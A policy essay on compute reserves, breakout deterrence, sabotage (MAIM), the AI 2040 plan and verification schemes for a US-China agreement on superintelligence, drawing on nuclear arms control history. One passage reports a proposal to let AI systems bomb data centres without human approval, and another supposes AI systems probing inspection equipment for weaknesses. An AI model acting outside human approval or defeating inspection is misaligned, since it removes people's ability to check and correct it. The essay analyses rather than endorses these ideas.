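The Joint Chiefs of Staff could accept the 1963 test ban partly because American readiness to resume testing limited what cheating could achieve. The same reasoning is the best argument for letting states hedge under an AI agreement. A government may gain very little from breaking out if its rival could catch up quickly or stop the project by force.

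Let *G* be what a state gains from a successful breakout, *C* what it loses from a failed one, and *q* the probability that its rival's response makes it fail. The prospect of that response deters a breakout if *q* is at least

*G* / (*G* + *C*).

With an invented gain of 10 from a successful breakout and loss of 40 from a failed one, a 20 per cent chance of failure is enough to deter an attempt. If the gain is 160 and the loss is still 40, the chance has to be 80 per cent. A reserve can make failure more likely, but if governments think superintelligence would be decisive, the gain they expect is enormous and the response to a breakout has to be almost certain to work.

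### Deterrence without weapons

Theorists of nuclear disarmament proposed deterring breakout by ensuring that other countries could match it, long before anyone applied the idea to AI. *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford 2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American government report of March 1946. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The authority could not have defended a plant against the army of the country around it, so the report recommended spreading the plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs to avoid falling behind. The United States proposed a version of the scheme to the United Nations, where it failed.

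The strategist Herman Kahn later argued that the capacity to mobilise industry for war might be especially valuable under arms control. A state that could react quickly to violations could safely sign a treaty that did not fully protect against them. In a 1962 article, "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament", Thomas Schelling argued that deterrence would survive complete disarmament because states could still rearm. He thought a disarmed world would be stable only if falling behind in a new arms race was not too dangerous and governments could take their time responding to ambiguous evidence of cheating.

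In *The Abolition* (1984), the journalist Jonathan Schell turned the idea into a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons. Nobody could erase the knowledge of how to build them, so he proposed to rely on it as a deterrent: "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." The treaty would let countries keep facilities for rearmament and regulate how ready they could be. A country that secretly built an arsenal would soon face rivals that had built their own.

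Michael Mazarr's "virtual nuclear arsenals", which he proposed in 1995 and developed in a 1997 book, were closer to real arsenals. States would take their weapons apart but keep the warheads, missiles and guidance systems, and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. Such a state could answer a violation, or commit one, much sooner than a state that had only factories and blueprints.

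### The rush to rearm

Charles Glaser criticised this line of thought in his 1998 article "The Flawed Case for Nuclear Disarmament". He argued that the major powers would disarm only if their relations were already so good that their existing weapons posed little danger. If relations later worsened, the powers would race to rearm, and that race could be more dangerous than the arsenals they had given up.

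Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, described what the race to rearm might look like. A dozen or so countries would have plans to rebuild their weapons at a moment's notice, with practice drills and lists of each other's nuclear facilities to attack. The first to finish a few bombs could use them on its enemy's laboratories, or threaten to, while it built more. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, he noted, and he expected responsible governments to hide some in case of war because they would have to assume that others were doing the same.

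Schelling also worried about plans to store warheads apart from their missiles. An attacker can disable such a weapon by destroying the warhead, the missile or the means of bringing them together, so a disassembled arsenal may be easier to destroy than an assembled one. A compute reserve has a similar weakness, because its owner needs chips, electricity, cooling and a copy of the model's weights, and an enemy might need to remove only one of them.

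If countries saw disarmament failing, he suggested, they might avoid the rush by agreeing to rearm together, each building a small deterrent under the inspections already in place.

In a reply, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that great powers would disarm only if they accepted that a few nuclear weapons are of little use for defeating armies, and that they would also set up a strong system for answering violations with conventional forces. They would therefore be less eager to rearm in a crisis than Schelling feared, and less frightened if a rival did. This is plausible for the governments that sign the treaty, but less so for their successors, who might not inherit the beliefs or friendly relations that made it possible.

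### Would finishing second deter anyone?

A country that builds its first nuclear bomb a few months after its rival can still deter that rival if it survives those months, because a few bombs can destroy several cities however many the rival has. Nobody knows whether a country that built the second superintelligence could deter its rival in the same way. By the time the second system was ready, the first might have improved itself further, broken into the second country's computers or helped to design a defence against its missiles.

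Suppose two states have equal reserves and could each break out in 24 months. If one cheats and the other notices after two months, the victim finishes two months behind. The cheater has gained little if the victim can tolerate a six-month lag, but if the victim can tolerate only one month, the reserve has failed even though it worked as planned. A larger reserve than its rival's would have let the victim close the gap, but only one of the two states can have the larger reserve.

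The analogy also fails in a way that favours AI agreements, because Schelling's disarmed countries would have given up the weapons that made them hard to conquer, while the United States and China would keep theirs. If Fearon is right that superintelligence would not defeat a nuclear deterrent, the loser of an AI race would still be fairly safe, and a compute reserve would make cheating even less attractive. If he is wrong, finishing second may be worth nothing. A reserve therefore deters cheating best when losing the race is least dangerous, which helps to explain why some strategists would rather stop the leader than catch up with it.

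### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed such a strategy with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argued that no great power would let a rival gain a monopoly on superintelligence, because it could not count on surviving one. If a state tried to dominate, its rivals would sabotage its AI project, perhaps first by hacking in to spoil training runs, then by attacking its power supply, and finally by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. They called this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

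Unlike a compute reserve, the strategy of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doesn't require the victim of a breakout to build anything. The victim only has to delay its rival, which is probably easier. They described the condition as potentially stable, but thought that governments would have to maintain it by explaining in advance how they would escalate, moving data centres away from cities and making the data centres more open to inspection.

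Critics doubt that states could detect a bid for dominance in time. Radar can detect a missile launch, but the decisive step in AI might be a better training method that a few researchers discussed in a meeting. Hendrycks and his colleagues reply that a crash programme's data centres would be easy to find, and that many researchers at American companies have family in rival countries, which gives foreign intelligence services a way to learn about the work. Both points are reasonable for an enormous project that has been running for months, but they are less reassuring about a sudden advance in an ordinary commercial data centre. A rival might learn of such an advance only after it had made a large difference.

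The other common objection is that sabotage could escalate. Bombing a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be an attack on the territory of a nuclear power, which might retaliate against far more than data centres. MAIM's proponents hope that hacking would usually be enough and that an agreed ladder of responses would keep a conflict limited. The ladder would help if both sides accepted that a breakout was under way, but a state that believed it was complying with the agreement would see the first response as an unprovoked attack.

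Even a successful attack might not achieve much. One simulation of strikes on AI compute assumed that the victim would keep building data centres as planned. Destroying 50 to 90 per cent of its existing chips caused little delay, because so many new ones were on the way. Attacking chip factories as well caused longer delays, but no strike launched in the final year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. The attacker would have needed to hit several dozen sites. The victim could also recover much of the loss by giving nine tenths of its surviving chips to its best company. In some of the milder cases, that company ended up with more compute for research than it would have had without the attack.

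The simulation covered only attacks on compute, so it cannot show whether killing key researchers or repeatedly corrupting a company's software would work better. But a threat that yields a three-year delay at the risk of nuclear war is a weak basis for a permanent agreement. It might be more useful for gaining time to negotiate one.

### How readiness to sabotage alarms a complying state

To be able to disable its rival's data centres after a breakout, a state has to map their power supplies, recruit insiders and plant software in their control systems while the agreement is still working. If the rival discovers this, it will see preparations for an attack on facilities that comply with the agreement.

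Sabotage would also be useful to a state planning a breakout of its own. In the earlier example, the victim of a breakout finished two months behind and could tolerate being six behind. Suppose Washington has tools that could delay a Chinese programme by a year. If Washington cheated and used them, China would finish 14 months behind. Beijing would be in danger even if American officials had acquired the tools only to enforce the agreement.

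China could respond by burying its data centres, spreading them out or keeping a secret reserve that American saboteurs could not find. Each of these would weaken the threat of American sabotage and make a Chinese breakout harder to detect or stop. A cautious American planner would then want better tools for detecting or stopping one, even though both governments might have started out wanting only to deter cheating.

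A bomber deters because the enemy knows it exists, but a state that reveals how it would break into a rival's data centre gives the rival the information needed to fix the flaw. A government may therefore have to choose between making its threat credible and keeping the ability to carry it out. It can also lose that ability when engineers happen to update the system. In a crisis, a state that feared losing its access could be tempted to use it while it still worked.

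### The AI 2040 plan

The AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit, tried to build mutual sabotage into an agreement instead of leaving it to spies. Its scenario *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, describes how the United States and China might delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. Five of its authors put the chance that governments will follow the plan at between 3 and 15 per cent, according to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026).

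In the scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 to declare their chips, pause new training and inspect each other's data centres until each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI compute. Development then resumes under shared limits, and almost all research becomes public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they stop increasing its abilities for several years while researchers learn how to make more powerful systems safe. Thomas Larsen, the lead author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the transition over perhaps a decade instead of one year.

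The plan lets the world's supply of compute grow to the equivalent of 60 billion of Nvidia's H100 chips by 2034, which is unusual for a plan to slow AI down. It does so for two main reasons. With plenty of compute, developers can use safer but less efficient methods, such as having models reason in words that people can read. Compute is also easier to control than algorithms, because governments can guard and switch off a data centre but cannot recall an algorithm that has leaked.

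All this compute would be a vast hedge if either side could keep it when the deal failed, so the plan tries to prevent that. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would put its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, American forces could move to seize the Chinese sites in Canada, and China would destroy the equipment before they arrived. The United States would likewise destroy its equipment in Mongolia before Chinese forces could seize it. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival government to keep running, so each country could shut down the other's machines without using force. The plan's term for this arrangement is mutually assured compute destruction.

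Each country would store a smaller stock of chips where the other could not destroy it. The stocks would reflect the balance of compute before the deal, so both countries could return to roughly where they had started. This resembles the joint rearmament that Schelling suggested, except that the countries would agree on the terms years before they needed them.

The plan also reverses the Acheson-Lilienthal scheme. In 1946 American officials wanted each power to have dangerous plants on its own soil, so that if one power seized the plants on its territory, the others could do the same. Larsen and his colleagues would put each power's data centres where it could not hold them, so that no seizure would succeed. Their approach seems right for AI because finishing second might be useless, as it would not be with bombs, so it is safer if neither side can start.

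One author explains that the arrangement would not work if the data centres were far from the rival. If they were in a remote or friendly country, the United States might be able to defend them, the two armies might fight over them, or China might decide that destroying them was not worth the trouble.

### How long the authors expect the deal to last

The AI 2040 team does not expect the deal to be especially durable. One author estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously decline in its first ten years. Another estimates about a 20 per cent chance that a covert project would overtake the deal, or come close enough to force the other side to act. If these risks were independent, the plan would have a 40 per cent chance of avoiding both over the decade. They probably are not independent, because the discovery of a covert project could itself end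 the deal. Both estimates are personal judgements, supported by modelling of how many chips a government could hide.

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that its authors are in a hurry because arms agreements decay, and because chips and algorithms improve until a few hidden machines can do what once required a city-sized data centre. He assumes that China hides 1.5 per cent of the chips, and he reports an estimate that China would need more than ten years to turn them into a decisive advantage.

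The AI Futures Project gives the covert project in its scenario less than a 10 per cent chance of winning undetected, and infers that a government would not think it worth trying. A reader commenting on its blog disagreed, arguing that China could gain from signing the deal and cheating even if the secret project never won, because the deal would have slowed the United States down. If so, *C*, the loss from a failed breakout in the earlier formula, could be small or even negative for the country that starts out behind. The threat to destroy China's legal data centres is meant to make that loss large, so the objection depends on whether the United States would carry out the threat over a project that was unlikely to win.

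### When growing compute makes failure worse

The most serious criticism of the plan concerns what happens if the deal fails, which its authors consider about as likely as not. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares the plan to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. Forethought is broadly sympathetic to the plan but doubts that accumulating so much compute is wise.

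The AI Futures Project's figures have compute growing about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. The table shows how long an explosion would take after the agreement breaks down, assuming one would have taken a year in 2030. The 2031 row applies the same rule to the plan's rate of compute growth.

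| Start of year | Compute compared with 2030 | Speed of an intelligence explosion | Time it would take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 | A year |
| 2031 | About 5 times | About 3 times | About four months |
| 2033 | About 100 times | About 25 times | About two weeks |
| 2040 | About 10,000 times | About 600 times | About 15 hours |

These speeds come from extending a rule of thumb far beyond anything researchers have observed, and data shortages or slow physical experiments could reduce them. But the direction of the effect is hard to dispute. If governments made an agreement because they feared a year-long intelligence explosion, the agreement could leave them facing one that finished before their cabinets could meet to discuss it.

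Unused algorithms would add to the danger. Under the plan, researchers publish new methods even if governments consider them too dangerous to use, so a cheater would have forbidden improvements ready to install. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to start an explosion. Forethought concludes that the extra compute matters much more to people who think an ordinary race would probably turn out well than to people who think it would almost certainly end in disaster, since the second group has little left to lose.

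A co-author of the plan accepts much of this, writing that building more compute could easily leave the world in more danger than if there had been no slowdown, unless governments prepare to dispose of it. The plan's answer is mutual destruction of compute, so the case for the whole plan depends on whether that would work.

Forethought doubts that it would. Inspectors might need several days to detect a violation, especially if the cheater had millions of expert-level AI systems looking for weaknesses in the inspection equipment. By then, the cheater might have disabled the remote shutdown and sent troops to defend its sites. It could also have copied its improved models and new algorithms elsewhere, which would preserve its most valuable gains even if it lost every chip abroad. A third major AI power would complicate things further. If China could reach some European data centres that the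 United States could not, Washington would have to rely on Beijing to destroy them.

Forethought would prefer to freeze the supply of chips and let AI improve slowly through better software. Its main argument is that governments could add chips later if this went badly, but would find it very hard to demolish data centres and factories that their economies had come to depend on. With this approach, algorithms would be more likely to leak to covert projects, and developers might have to use methods that are harder to check for safety. The main argument still seems right, and it strengthens the case for caps on reserves.

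### Would anyone destroy the data centres?

As Forethought points out, the plan requires China to destroy American data centres when the United States cheats, knowing that it will lose its own. Nuclear deterrence, by contrast, works when fear of retaliation stops both sides from using their weapons. The same fear would lead each country to leave the other's data centres alone.

China would have another reason to hesitate before enforcing the agreement. In the scenario, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute by 2040 and China has 20. The protected stocks follow the balance before the deal, so they are 80 per cent American and 8 per cent Chinese. Enforcement would therefore take China from more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. The plan also keeps factories and robots in special zones within the rival's reach, because a cheater could otherwise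 use them to rebuild quickly. China would lose these too, and by then they would make up most of the physical economy.

The imbalance creates suspicion in the other direction too. An American president who wanted China further behind would gain from a collapse that destroyed both sides' new compute. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the plan, suggests that China might also see an advantage in a collapse if its economy depended less on AI chips than America's did. Each government could therefore suspect the other of looking for a pretext. The critique adds that China might reject the arrangement for fear that a senile or unstable American president would trigger a collapse.

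The same critic objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, a Chinese company discovers a way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators think it too dangerous and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten until they agree on a ban. The critic asks why either country would put its economy at a rival's mercy without knowing how they would settle such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that even an agreement with so little structure would be much better than the present situation, and invited proposals for a better one. Michael O'Hanlon similarly argued in a 2012 Brookings paper that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules for when major powers could rearm after a violation.

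If the machinery worked perfectly, neither side would gain by striking first, because both would lose their new data centres and return to their stored chips. This is an improvement on Schelling's disarmed world, where the first country to finish a bomb could use it to stop the others. The incentive to strike first returns once a state thinks it might destroy its rival's compute and keep some of its own. It might have found a way around the shutdown messages, or believe that its troops could hold a few sites for a week. Even a small chance of this could be tempting if success meant permanent superiority, and a state that suspected its rival of such plans would want to act before the rival was ready.

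Destroying the data centres makes sense for a government when the probability that a breakout is real is greater than *K* / *H*, where *K* is the harm from destroying them and *H* is the harm from ignoring a real breakout. If *K* is 30 and *H* is 100, the government should act at any probability above 30 per cent, so it might wreck both economies over a suspicion that was probably false. As the economy came to depend on AI, *K* might rise to 80. The government would then wait until it was 80 per cent sure, and a cheater would know that it could safely create a good deal of suspicion.

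Waiting also becomes more dangerous as compute accumulates. By Forethought's figures, a government that spent three days checking a suspicion in 2033 would give a rival time to complete about a fifth of an intelligence explosion. In 2040, the rival would complete the whole explosion on the first day. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove from the decision the people who might recognise a false alarm.

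The arrangement therefore seems likely to weaken the incentive for a slow, deliberate breakout, but to shift the incentive to strike first to the moment when one side suspects the other of cheating. Schelling's 1962 test for a disarmed world was whether governments could react to ambiguous evidence without haste. The AI 2040 deal might pass that test in its first year or two, when an intelligence explosion would still take months and there would be few new data centres to lose, but passing would become harder as the two countries built more of them.

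## Limits, disclosure and signals that make hedges less alarming

A treaty could avoid some of the danger of accumulated data centres by capping reserves at a low level from the start. In the earlier breakout calculation, the number of chips that two cautious governments added depended on detection time, tolerable lag and each planner's pessimism about the rival. A cap stops them from adding chips, but they remain as worried as before unless one of those three factors also changes.

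### The limits in the draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the draft treaty of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades, while letting people keep using existing AI.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
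| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it first |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | The state must declare it within 120 days and keep it at a monitored site |

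The ceiling is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip rule would apply to few individuals.

The draft also deals directly with hedges. A council, at first only the United States and China, could limit how many AI chips members make each year, so that none could stockpile enough for a quick breakout. Spare and broken chips would count as working ones until inspectors had overseen their destruction. Members would also have to stop research into more efficient training, better chips and ways of training across scattered sites.

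These rules would shorten detection time, because inspectors who found an undeclared cluster of 20 H100s would not have to work out what it was for. The research ban might also lengthen the tolerable lag, since a few months' lead matters less when AI is hardly improving.

Low limits are less helpful with a pessimistic planner. Suppose, as before, that detection takes two months and each state could tolerate finishing six months behind. If both sides have the same breakout time, a planner feels safe only when subtracting no more than four months from the estimate of the rival's breakout time. Four months is 17 per cent of a 24-month estimate, but only 7 per cent if the treaty cut reserves until a breakout took 60 months. Low limits therefore make a planner worry about smaller percentage errors in the estimate, and a small hidden stock of chips could cause an error of that size.

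Low limits still give diplomats more time. If a rival were twice as fast as everyone thought, it would finish 10 months after detection in the first case and 28 months after detection in the second.

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a hidden site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about a site with 1,000, and expect one with fewer than 100 to be hard to find. On their assumptions about chip speed, 1,000 well-connected H100s would reach the forbidden 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and 10²⁶ in a little over three years. They expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips, which they say could undermine the whole agreement.

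Destroying all AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen breakout time much further, perhaps to a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against it because they think inspectors can track chips well enough and because existing AI is useful.

The research ban would be harder to check. The leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work, so the draft proposes to interview such researchers and track their jobs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, from rewards for whistleblowers to reviews of training code, but says some are not ready to use. A standby research team that never trained anything large might escape most of these methods.

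### Proving compliance without inviting attack

Planners would discount their estimates less if they could see more of what the rival was doing. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom agree to such transparency because the access inspectors need to confirm compliance may also reveal how to attack the host state.

In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other may monitor it. Leaving out the discount for delay, the first state complies if

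[λ + τ × (1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ × *G* − *k*.

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds before the next check, and τ is the chance that monitors notice an attempt that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the most the deal can offer for compliance, *G* is how much better success is than punishment, and *k* is the cost of trying. A cheat loses *S* if it fails and is caught, and also if it succeeds, because success soon becomes obvious.

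With invented values of 20 for *S*, 50 for *G* and 1 for *k*, a state with a 20 per cent chance of succeeding between checks will comply if monitors have at least a 31 per cent chance of noticing. If its chance of success rises to 40 per cent, monitors need a 92 per cent chance. A compute reserve raises λ, so the reserves most useful in an emergency also need the closest inspection.

The host, for its part, will refuse inspections that reveal so much that the other side would do better to attack or race than to keep the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the host can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman show that if monitoring revealed nothing except whether the host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

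Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq in the 1990s. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The agency responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspection teams had been infiltrated by the CIA, which was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman cite research that found no evidence for the usual explanation of Iraq's behaviour, which is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons.

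The 1987 treaty that abolished American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles had a better outcome. The United States had earlier demanded inspections anywhere and at any time, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The two sides settled for narrower access. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

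A government that declared a compute reserve would have a problem closer to Iraq's. The draft treaty's register would list the location, type and number of chips at every site, and how they were connected. Inspectors would need much of this information to confirm that a reserve was idle, but a saboteur could use it too. Scher and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a state whose chips are easy to disable has less hope of completing a breakout. But a state that keeps a reserve because it fears a rival's breakout would worry that the rival might disable the reserve first.

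As a compromise, a government could declare how many chips it has but not where they are. It could hand over a sealed list of sites, and inspectors could open a few entries at random each month and visit those sites. This would limit what a saboteur could learn at any one time. The visits would show that the listed chips were where they should be, but not that the list was complete.

In the breakout calculation, good disclosure could prevent the slide from 24 months to 8. If it persuaded both governments to count on four fifths of each other's estimated breakout time, and let them detect a breakout at once, neither would have a reason to add chips.

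### What inspectors could check in 2026

Designers of AI agreements largely agree on what inspectors would need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals and finds that they share many measures. But the most useful of these measures are the least developed.

| Check | What it could show about a reserve | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | Whether the declared chips are there | Ready |
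| Trade records | Whether the declared total is plausible | Ready |
| Power meters | Whether the chips are idle | Ready |
| Slow connections between chips | That the chips can serve customers but not easily train a large model | Experiments and a prototype |
| Taps on cables leaving the site | What data goes in and out | Designs, with small trials in planning |
| Meters and off-switches inside chips | How much work each chip does, with a way to stop it | Research |
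| Proof of training | Which model the chips trained, and how | Research |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* ranks the mechanisms in the last two rows among those a treaty would need most. In 2025 *Verification for International AI Governance* concluded that, with serious effort, states could verify compliance with rules about data centres within a few years. They would have to install special monitoring equipment and build a data centre that both sides trusted to analyse the results without exposing secrets.

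Slow connections are a promising way to limit what a reserve can do, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips that answer users' questions. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirmed that a limit on this traffic can hamper training while still allowing ordinary use, and the engineering company Amodo has built a prototype.

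In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's outside cables would cost less than 0.01 per cent as much as the data centre itself. Tapping the much heavier traffic inside the building would be harder. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record a fingerprint of everything that crosses the outside cable, which inspectors could later compare with the operator's account.

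A design in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* comes closest to solving Coe and Vaynman's problem. Inspectors would receive only an answer in a form both sides had agreed in advance, such as whether a data centre had kept to the rules, and neither side would have to trust the other's processors. If it worked, it would resemble the sensor at the missile factory. But Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes engineers still deciding how to build small demonstrations. None of this equipment can monitor a site that inspectors do not know about.

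### Gestures that a greedy state would not make

Inspections cannot show what a government intends to do with a permitted reserve. To reassure its rival, the government has to do something that a greedy state would lose too much by copying. Kydd (2000) showed that this can work if security seekers are more willing than greedy states to take risks for cooperation, an argument he developed in his 2005 book.

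Spending money may not be enough to show that a state only wants security. Suppose a rival's trust is worth 10 to a security seeker but 15 to a greedy state, which plans to exploit it. If a gesture cost 12, the greedy state would make it and the security seeker would not. Destroying part of a reserve might work better. The security seeker might lose insurance worth 8, while the greedy state might lose 20 because it would also give up some of its means of breaking out, so only the security seeker would do it.

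Real gestures are less conclusive. Suppose Washington sees a 30 per cent chance that Beijing is greedy. It thinks a security seeker would make a certain gesture 60 per cent of the time and a greedy state 10 per cent. If Beijing makes the gesture, Washington should lower its estimate to 7 per cent, which is below the 14 per cent limit in the earlier trust game, where being left behind was very damaging. If Beijing does not, Washington should raise its estimate to 49 per cent. Publicly demanding a gesture can therefore backfire, because a peaceful government may have good reasons to refuse.

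Yoder and Haynes's laboratory study, *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, found that costly gestures had the kind of effect Kydd predicted, but that players trusted each other less and cooperated less often than his model implied.

### Gorbachev's troop cuts

Kydd's main historical example is Mikhail Gorbachev. In a speech to the United Nations on 7 December 1988, Gorbachev promised to cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 troops, or about a tenth, without asking for anything in return. He also promised to withdraw 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Those tanks would have been especially useful for invading Western Europe, so a greedy Soviet Union should have wanted to keep them there.

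The offer surprised the American government. Two weeks earlier, its intelligence agencies had judged that Moscow would prefer to trade reductions with NATO. They thought the Soviets might reorganise their units mainly to make them fight better and present this as a unilateral cut, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2018).

Many Americans looked for reasons why the Soviet Union might be giving up little. The Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement* noted that the Soviet Union was running short of recruits and would still have more than twice as many troops as the United States. It also asked whether the cuts would fall on combat units or construction brigades. In *Skeptical U.S. Aides Ponder Kremlin ‘Gift’ of Troop Cut* (Los Angeles Times, 1988), military officials said they feared the offer would make American allies complacent. Brent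 Scowcroft, who became national security adviser soon after the speech, later dismissed it as largely rhetorical.

The withdrawals themselves were more persuasive. In October 1989 the National Intelligence Council (1989), which prepares assessments for the whole American government, reported that about half of the promised units and equipment had left Eastern Europe and that the withdrawal was real. It also noted that the remaining divisions were getting more artillery. This qualified endorsement took ten months, even though satellites could observe the withdrawals.

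Gorbachev was much less willing to disclose Soviet military spending. He told the Politburo that it was more than twice as high as America's and that publishing the figures would ruin his new foreign policy. The cuts also hurt him at home by angering the Soviet military, and the National Security Archive connects that anger to the attempted coup against him in August 1991.

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, is more pessimistic. Using Gorbachev as one of three cases, he argues that military gestures large enough to convince a rival will often leave a state exposed to attack. Reassurance is no easier even in Jervis's safest situation, where defence has the advantage and is easy to distinguish from attack. Every state then has reason to buy defensive weapons, so buying them proves little, and a state must make large concessions to show that it is peaceful. Montgomery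 concludes that a state can safely reveal its motives only if attack and defence are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

If a small lead would be decisive, AI probably fails on both counts. Gorbachev also had thousands of nuclear weapons to deter an attack on the Soviet Union, so he could withdraw tanks from East Germany. A government that believed a rival's superintelligence could defeat its nuclear weapons would find it much harder to give up chips.

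### What a government could give up

Destroying chips in front of foreign inspectors would be the closest equivalent to withdrawing tanks. The owner would have to destroy good ones, because scrapping chips already due for replacement, like disbanding construction brigades, would give up little capability. Even then, the effect might not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that training becomes three times as efficient each year. At that rate, better methods would take five weeks to make up for losing a tenth of a country's chips, and less than eight months to make up for losing half.

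Deleting stored model weights would be less convincing. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* lists proof of secure erasure among the technologies that some inspection schemes would need. Such a proof could show that an owner had wiped a particular device, but not that no copy existed elsewhere.

A more practical gesture would be for the owner to keep the chips but slow the connections between them and let inspectors seal the equipment. The owner could still use the reserve for training after a rival's breakout, but only by breaking the seals, which the rival would notice at once. Losing the chance of surprise would hurt a greedy state more than a security seeker. The gesture would also leave the owner less exposed than destroying the reserve would.

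The seals would help only if reconnecting the chips took long enough for the other side to respond. They would also become less useful if AI progress came to depend less on training new models and more on running existing ones, because chips with slow connections could still run them. A government could begin by sealing a small part of its reserve and wait for its rival to do the same. That would be safer than sealing everything at once, but a greedy state could copy it without giving up much.

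### The leader and the follower want different limits

Even if both sides trusted the inspectors completely, they would still have to agree on how many chips each could keep. Suppose the United States has four times as many chips as China and would need 12 months to break out, while China would need 48. These figures are invented, but the United States does have far more compute.

Freezing chip stocks at present levels would suit Washington. If the United States then broke out, China would finish 36 months behind, even if it had known every American figure and noticed the breakout on the first day. Halving both stocks could widen the gap. If it doubled each side's breakout time, the United States would need 24 months instead of 12 and China 96 instead of 48, so China would finish 72 months behind. An equal cap at China's level would remove the gap, but the United States would have to give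 up three quarters of its chips. Inspectors could verify any of these limits, but that would not get the two governments to agree on one.

Governments have often used arms control to improve their position. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, lists advantage, disarmament and stability among its main purposes, and argues that the Nixon administration pursued several of these at once in the ABM Treaty. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) similarly argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations shaped the strategic arms talks at the end of the Cold War in ways that supported American military superiority. China would have reason to examine an American proposal for a freeze with this history in mind. American critics would object to the MIRI draft, which acknowledges that it "cedes the U.S. technological lead".

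Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that adversaries have to be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how inspectors would enforce one. Each side weighs what both would gain from agreeing against its hope of better terms. Coe and Vaynman think this explains less than it seems to, because even a state that values superiority should prefer to have it cheaply. Both sides could therefore save money by agreeing to preserve the existing balance, if they could verify compliance.

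Their reply works best when both sides expect the existing balance to last. China is building its own chip industry and may expect to catch up, while American officials may expect export controls to widen their lead. If each side expects its position to improve, each will want to wait. Washington could offer to sell China more advanced chips for monitored civilian use in exchange for Chinese consent to a smaller reserve. But according to Bessent, China has been passing up American chips it is already allowed to buy, so this offer may appeal less to Beijing than it would have a few years ago.
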